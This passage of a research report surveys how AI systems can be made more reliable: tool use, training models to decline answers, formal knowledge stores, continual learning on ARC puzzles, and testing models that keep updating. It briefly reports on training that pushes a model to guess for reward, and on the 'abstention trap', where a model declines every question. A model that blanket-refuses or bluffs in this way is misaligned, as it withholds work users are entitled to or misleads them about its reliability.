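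The model also has to use the tool's result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined errors by four models on four sets of mathematics problems. In every combination of model and problem set, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the model kept its own wrong result after the tool had given the right one. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) notes that a calculator could in principle remove all multiplication errors. However, a system that chooses when to use a calculator can still fail before or after the calculation.

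Software can avoid this by running a check every time, whatever the model decides. Lean does this for formal proofs, and its guarantee covers every case of the theorem, including cases nobody tried. No other repair described here covers a whole family so completely. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended question.

Most tasks have no such checker, so developers often use another model as a judge. These judges are improving quickly. In the grading test by Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's older o1 caught only 25.2% of the faulty solutions, while Claude Fable 5 caught about five in six.

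### Training a model to decline

A model that can't always be right can still indicate when it is likely to be wrong, but training often discourages this. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that when a reward only distinguishes right answers from everything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score and sometimes raises it.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adds a third reward. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. A model with probability p of being right should answer only if it can expect to gain points:

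p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of λ = 1 for wrong answers, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With λ = 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure. A developer can therefore set a higher penalty for wrong medical advice than for wrong homework help.

A model may learn to decline every question, which *KARL* (2026) calls the "abstention trap". Early in training, most attempts are wrong, so declining is the easiest way to improve the reward. Once the model almost always declines, it produces too few right answers to learn from.

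Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, avoid the trap by changing what training maximizes:

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as raising it from 40% to 80%. Training therefore keeps pushing the model toward right answers even when they have become rare. A small Qwen3 model trained with a standard method ended up declining to answer every training problem, but with the new method it solved 21% and declined 58%.

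The researchers then trained a larger Qwen3 model, with 4 billion weights, to follow instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from the AIME competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model attempted every problem under the boldest instruction, about 21% of its answers were right. Under the most cautious instruction, about two thirds were right, but the model declined nearly three quarters of the problems.

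Arora and colleagues also applied the method to Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game. A player can decline by making only safe moves, even if that leaves the board unfinished. Rewarding this at c = 0.5 reduced the share of games lost from 17% to 6% and, unexpectedly, raised the share completed from 67.4% to 77.4%. Playing cautiously may have led the model to positions that were easier to finish.

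It is less clear whether a model learns to recognize its limits in general. The model that Arora and colleagues trained on mathematics scored 0.677 on AbstentionBench, a test with unanswerable questions on subjects such as history and medicine. An ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found that training carried over to new subjects. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a small program trained on school mathematics to predict errors from a model's internal numbers worked nearly as well on olympiad problems. But *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that models trained to decline questions about dates and times had difficulty doing the same elsewhere.

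Larger models are also uneven at declining to answer. *TIAR* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored between 48.8 and 93.6 out of 100 on different parts of AbstentionBench. A model that reliably declines one kind of question may still guess at another, so users can't assume that an answer without a warning is safe to rely on.

### A public store of formal knowledge

Vinay Chaudhri, a computer scientist who works on knowledge representation, argues that models driven by data must keep making errors. He proposes a public store of formal knowledge, meaning facts and rules in a form that lets a program draw conclusions by logic. For the car-wash question, such a store might contain these rules:

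1. To wash a car at a car wash, the car must be there.
2. Driving a car to a place brings the car there.
3. Walking to a place leaves the car behind.

A program could conclude from these rules that the person should drive, whether the car wash is 50 meters or 5 kilometers away. The rules don't include distance, so a short distance can't lead the program to recommend walking. With more general rules about moving objects, the program could also answer a question about returning a rented van. Such rules would correct the answers to the whole family of questions, which training on the car-wash question alone might not do.

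Chaudhri's claim is plausible if it means that a model trained on a limited set of examples can't guarantee zero errors. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't determine how often errors occur. If the agent with the 50-step financial report made an error in 0.01% of steps instead of 1%, its chance of producing a correct report would rise from 61% to 99.5%. Models have improved rapidly as judges, which shows that error rates can fall a long way without reaching zero. For many uses, a system only has to be more reliable than the alternative, and people already accept human workers who make mistakes.

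A formal store wouldn't rule out errors either. People can enter a false rule or leave out an exception. A language model would also probably have to translate each everyday question into the store's notation. If the model mistranslated the question, as one did in the problem about Mike's letters, correct logic would lead to a wrong answer.

Everyday knowledge is also very hard to write down as rules. Douglas Lenat tried with a project called Cyc, which he began in 1984. Decades of work produced millions of hand-written statements but not the general common sense he had hoped for. Even the rules for the car wash need exceptions, which people handle without having listed them. The car may already be there, someone else may be bringing it, or the owner may be going only to pay in advance.

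AI may now make such rules much easier to write, since Claude helped produce a formal proof with 17 million lines of code. Lean could check that proof against fixed axioms, but there is no such check for whether a rule about car washes is true. People would have to review the rules or test them against real cases, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that formal knowledge is supposed to remove.

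Missing knowledge may not be the main problem, either. When models recommended walking to the car wash, the short distance seemed to outweigh something they had already learned. A public store of knowledge would help only if the system consulted it at the right moment and accepted the result, and models often fail to do either with a calculator. It would help even less with a model that miscounts steaming mugs, because the error occurs before any rule applies. Chaudhri's proposal is most promising in fields such as tax or drug interactions, where experts already write down explicit rules and software can consult them every time.

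## Experiments with learning after training

Chaudhri's public store of rules would keep new knowledge outside the model. Other researchers want the model itself to keep what it learns while people use it. This is called continual learning, and Hassabis lists it among the gaps in today's systems. Suppose an accountant tells a model that her firm's financial year ends in March. The model gets this right for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay fixed, so the next conversation starts from the old assumption.

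### Why further training damages old knowledge

The obvious remedy is to train the model on the correction, but the same weights take part in many different answers. A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network should output 10 for the input (1, 1) and has learned to do so with both weights at 5. A developer now wants an output of 2 for the input (1, 0), where the network gives 5. Because x₂ is 0, training changes only w₁, which falls to 2. The output for (1, 0) is now right, but the output for (1, 1) is 2 + 5 = 7 instead of 10.

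Weights of 2 and 8 would get both answers right, so the network could have stored both facts. Training did not find those weights because the examples did not include the old fact. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Their network learned to add one to a number, then learned to add two, and quickly lost its ability to add one.

Mixing old examples with the new ones, which researchers call replay, would lead the two-weight network to the right solution. For a frontier model, replay would mean training again on a large sample of everything the model has learned each time someone corrects it. Smaller updates also do less damage, as they did in Tsiokos's networks, but the model learns less from them.

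Researchers have tried three ways to avoid the damage. The first is to save what the model learns as text and leave the weights alone. The second is to change the weights for one task and then undo the change. The third is to make lasting changes to the weights, but change as little of the model as possible.

### Notes and searchable records

The simplest way to give a model memory is to put everything that has happened so far into its input. *SelfMem* (2026) explains that this history eventually becomes too long or too expensive to process, and that a summary may leave out a detail that matters later or preserve a fact that is no longer true. An early agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* compressed 2,416 memory entries into 106, which meant guessing what it would need later.

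Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 competition tried different ways to limit the history. According to ARC Prize, the leading system in mid-2026 dropped its oldest messages, while the runner-up rewrote a short set of reflections about every ten moves. Dropping old messages lets a system play forever, but the system loses its early discoveries.

PRO-LONG avoids the choice by letting a model search its complete history with code. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition for this approach. The earlier Duke University harness worked in a similar way. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it let a model run Python over its past actions and solved its three games about as efficiently as people.

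The saving comes from the model not having to read every board. In a game of 500 moves, the boards alone come to about two million characters. A short program can search them almost instantly and return only the three moves on which a certain door opened. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a developer's account of its own product, describes a setup that needs little software. The harness writes the current board to one file and adds it to a log, and Claude Opus 5 searches the log with scripts it writes itself.

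Searching works when something in the request prompts the model to look. The accountant's model may have a note about March and never consult it, because a request for a quarterly report doesn't mention the financial year. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tested cases where users had set conditions in earlier sessions and did not repeat them in new requests. When the system presented the retrieved notes in its usual way, it met 10 of 19 conditions. When the researchers presented the memory as standing instructions, it met 18 of 19. With a generic summary, it met 8 of 20, no better than with the original notes.

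A memory can contain the right fact and still fail because of its heading. These numbers are small, but the same change also raised the result on the hardest version from 8 to 15 of 19. It did not increase the number of conditions met on two other tests.

### Test-time training, step by step

Test-time training briefly adjusts a model's weights on the examples given in the task it is trying to solve. Researchers developed it furthest on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. Both consist of static puzzles on colored grids. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and gets two attempts.

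Three examples are far too few to train a network in the usual way, so the method first multiplies them. A typical version works like this:

1. Hide the answer to one of the examples and treat it as the question, with the other examples as the demonstrations. Three examples give three practice problems.
2. Turn, mirror and recolor each practice problem. A square has eight rotations and reflections, so three problems become 24 even before any recoloring.
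3. Train the model briefly on these problems, changing only a small set of added weights.
4. Give the adjusted model the real question in several rotated and recolored versions, undo the changes in its answers, and choose the answer with the most support.
5. Discard the added weights and start the next puzzle from the original model.

The second step is safe because it changes every grid in a practice problem in the same way. If the rule is that blocks fall to the bottom, a quarter turn produces a problem in which they all move to the left. The new rule is also consistent, and the model gets practice in working it out.

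For the third step, researchers often use a method called LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the two together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Training them takes less compute than training W. Deleting them restores the original model exactly, so training on one puzzle can't damage the model's performance on the next.

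In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that adjusting a model to each new puzzle made it up to six times as accurate as models that had only trained on similar puzzles. Their model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

Test-time training depends on having examples with known answers. A puzzle includes them, and a company that wants a hundred invoices sorted might supply ten it has already sorted the same way. With such examples, the method can help a model with an unfamiliar rule. It does little for the isolated everyday questions that models unexpectedly get wrong, such as whether to walk to the car wash, because those come without examples.

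### The record in the ARC competitions

ARC Prize's yearly competitions give the method a public record, because entrants have to run their systems offline on puzzles they have not seen.

| Year | Winner | Test | Score | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | the ARChitects | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Yes |
| 2025 | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | Yes |
| 2026 | Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Announcement does not specify |

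Scores dropped in 2025 because the test was harder. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, credit test-time training for the top scores in both of the first two years. The two 2025 winners, who work at NVIDIA, built on the ARChitects' system and added a lot of artificial practice data. According to NVIDIA, they used a version of a model with only 4 billion weights.

Their system cost only 20 cents a puzzle, but others scored higher. ARC Prize (2025) reports 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle for Claude Opus 4.5, whose weights stayed fixed. A harness from the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly, reached 54% at about $30 a puzzle. By late 2025, then, a model could adapt to a new puzzle as well by reasoning at length as by changing its weights, but at a higher cost.

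Some of the clearest evidence about what weight changes can do comes from systems with much lower scores. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. It has 76,000 weights, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle, and solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Because it had no earlier training, it must have extracted the rules of the puzzles it solved from their own examples, helped by what its designers built into the network.

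In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one small network from scratch on the examples from all the puzzles, including the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

In 2026 the top score on ARC-AGI-2 nearly quadrupled. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, reached 91.25%, and four teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target. The team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says the system inferred each rule from a few examples, using open-source AI and no internet access. It doesn't say whether the system changed its weights for each puzzle. Chen and her collaborator Simon Frieder described their approach in a separate paper and released the code.

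Faisal attributes the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Test-time adaptation is broader than test-time training, because it also includes writing a program for a puzzle, running it on the examples and correcting it. Better open models could also explain much of the gain. The 2024 and 2025 results are therefore evidence that temporary weight changes help, while the announced 2026 score shows only that some combination of methods can nearly solve the test.

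Practice on similar public puzzles may also have raised the scores, as Chollet and colleagues suspected of earlier ARC results. It would not explain the whole rise, because earlier entrants had the same puzzles.

### Changes that last

A system that discards its adjustments after each puzzle does not improve from one puzzle to the next. Several groups have tried to make weight changes permanent while limiting how much earlier learning is lost.

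Jessy Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), limited the damage by choosing which weights to change. Their network contains a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for each token. The method compares how often the network reads each slot on the new text and on ordinary text. It then updates only the slots read unusually often on the new text, so slots that help with nearly every sentence stay unchanged.

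The researchers taught the network new facts in three ways and then measured its score on a standard set of older questions. The network learned the new facts about equally well each way, but its score on the older questions fell by very different amounts.

| What training could change | Fall in the score on older questions |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| A small LoRA addition | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

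The second row shows a risk of the method that works so well for single puzzles. A LoRA addition contains few weights, but it affects every answer while it remains in place. Test-time training is harmless because the addition is discarded afterward.

A loss of 11% is a great improvement, but it is still a lot for a system meant to learn every day. If ten rounds of new facts each lowered the remaining score by 11%, it would fall to 31% of its original level. Losses may not accumulate so regularly, but an experiment with one round of learning can't rule out that they would.

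Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues worked on the training material instead. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), they describe SEAL, which has a model write its own:

1. The model reads a passage and writes out facts that follow from it.
2. A copy of the model trains on this text.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning favors the kind of text that led to the best answers.

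Training on the passage itself raised the model's accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training on text that the model had learned to write for itself raised it to 47.0%, slightly higher than training on text from the much larger GPT-4.1. A single statement of a fact seems to be poor training material, and stating its consequences makes the fact easier to use. But SEAL does nothing to protect earlier knowledge, and accuracy on earlier passages declined as the model trained on new ones.

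SOAR, which took second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, also learns from its own output. It searches for programs that solve ARC puzzles and trains the model on the record of the search. Failed attempts are useful for training because a program that doesn't solve its intended puzzle is still a correct answer to some other puzzle. ARC Prize reports that SOAR scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

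Changing the architecture is a more ambitious approach. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google built a network called Hope, whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts respond to the current text, while the slow parts change rarely, so what has proved useful lasts longer in them. In their tests, Hope predicted text better than a standard network of similar size. This supports the design as a language model, but it is much weaker evidence about what such a network would retain after months of use, which is what matters here.

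The training signal also affects how much a model forgets. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning on a model's own answers caused less forgetting than training on answers from another source. It also cites a study that found severe forgetting when tasks came one after another. A method can therefore cause little forgetting after one new skill but much more after several.

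### Notes and weights on the same test

None of these experiments compares lasting weight changes with simply keeping notes, so they can't show whether the weight changes are worthwhile. Lenton and colleagues built a test for that comparison. It presents a system with 25 ARC-AGI-1 puzzle rules over 200 rounds. A rule appears in a few rounds, disappears for a while and then returns with a new grid, so it helps to remember the rule rather than the old answer.

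The learner pays for help. Each example it asks for costs one point and so does each wrong answer, up to eight of either, while failing a puzzle costs 16. A puzzle solved after two examples and one wrong answer costs 3 points, or 19% of the maximum. Afterward the researchers freeze the system and test it on fresh grids for the 25 old rules and on 100 rules it has never met. They compare its costs with those of the same system when its memory is wiped before every puzzle:

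share saved = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / cost without memory

The main experiments used two models, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

| Learner | Saved on old rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| GLM, its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM, told to store a tested program for each rule | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen, weights trained on GLM's replies | 57% | 29% |

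In a larger comparison over three runs, GLM's own notes saved 25% on old rules, less than the 44% saved by software that only stored each example the model had paid for and showed it again. On new rules, the notes saved 7%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The notes often failed because the model didn't see them when it needed them. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six entries at a time and chose them before the puzzle was known, so the right rule reached the model on 40 of 154 returns. When GPT-6 Luna played in the same harness, it never marked a note for use in later sessions, so nothing carried over. Instructions to write a program for each puzzle, test it and reuse it removed most of these problems and raised Luna's savings on old rules to between 62% and 72% in three harnesses.

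Better note-keeping does not explain the second column, though. All the puzzles draw on the same 160 basic operations, so a learner could in principle have noted general lessons and applied them to new rules. No system that relied on notes did this to a measurable extent, even when Qwen had the programs and notes left by GLM, which had played the whole series and solved 98% of the puzzles.

Training changed that. After each round, Lenton and colleagues updated a LoRA adapter to make Qwen imitate what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen had reached. Part of the gain came from learning to operate the software, which had confused the untrained model. That model solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 31 in a simpler setup. Written guidance raised the score of 18 to between 22 and 33. The trained model solved 47 to 52, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

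Training the weights relied on a stronger teacher whose reasoning Qwen could copy, an advantage most real systems would lack. Attempts to train Qwen without such a teacher failed. The reported tests also cover only ARC puzzles, so we can't tell from them whether Qwen got worse at other subjects, where forgetting would do the most harm. Both models are also small, and a frontier model might draw general lessons from experience and write them down well enough to use them.

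### Are notes enough?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in 2025 that notes can't replace learning. He imagined a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt, then sends them away when it goes wrong and writes down what happened for the next student. In his view, nobody would play well just from reading the notes, however good they became. The results on new rules fit his argument, since Qwen made gains from practice that it did not make from GLM's notes.

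But a language model has advantages over the saxophone student. It can read a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours. It already has broad skills and may need to learn only local facts, such as when a firm's year ends or which customer objects to phone calls. Unlike the student, it can also store a skill as a program and run it. The best frontier models worked out the rules of nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3 without any change to their weights, as long as the harness preserved their reasoning.

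That success was in learning within one game. It doesn't show whether playing 50 games makes a model better at the next, which is closer to what an employer expects from a year of experience. On present evidence, notes are the better choice for anything that someone can state, check and look up, and they can also preserve a procedure for recurring work. Lasting weight changes seem better for improving at a whole class of tasks, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment with a small model and a teacher.

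A slower way to combine the two is for a system to keep notes from day to day while its developer trains the useful lessons into the next version, mixes in older material to prevent forgetting, and tests the result before anyone uses it. Lenton and colleagues expect something similar, with the harness becoming mainly a way to train the model inside it. The longer the wait between versions, the less this resembles a person learning on the job, but people still have a fixed version to test.

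### Testing a system that changes

A test of a model applies only to the weights it had when it was tested. If a hospital approves a system in January and the system updates itself every night, the version in use by March is not the one the hospital approved. Even a low risk per update adds up. If each weekly update has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 65%.

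Repeating the test after each update catches large faults more easily than small ones. If an update breaks a random share f of a system's tasks, a test of n randomly chosen tasks has this chance of including at least one of them:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of tasks broken | 300 test tasks | 3,000 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |

An update may fix ten tasks and break ten others without changing the average score, so results need to be checked task by task. This is a particular problem for a jagged system. Staff who have learned over months that a model mishandles one kind of contract will keep checking those contracts, even after an update has fixed that weakness and created a new one in contracts they trust. Learning during use could therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

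Temporary weight changes avoid the gradual drift because every task starts from the version the developer tested. But the weights that produce each answer are new and disappear afterward. Developers can test how well the procedure works on average, but they would have to save the added weights to investigate a particular mistake.

Notes also change how a system behaves, sometimes a great deal, as *RAG in a Trenchcoat* showed with the rewritten heading. A false note can mislead a model for months. But a person can read a note, correct it and see when it was added. If the accountant's firm moves its year-end from March to June, someone can delete the line about March. Making the same correction to a lasting weight change requires more training, which again risks forgetting.

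The problem grows when a system learns from many people. In the test by Lenton and colleagues, learning from two users at once raised the savings on new rules from 29% to 40%, and learning from four brought no further gain. Sharing what one customer teaches can help the others, but Lenton and colleagues warn that it could also pass one user's information to another, a risk they did not measure. Separate weights for each customer would prevent this but create many more versions to check. A developer with 1,000 customers and weekly updates would produce 52,000 versions a year.
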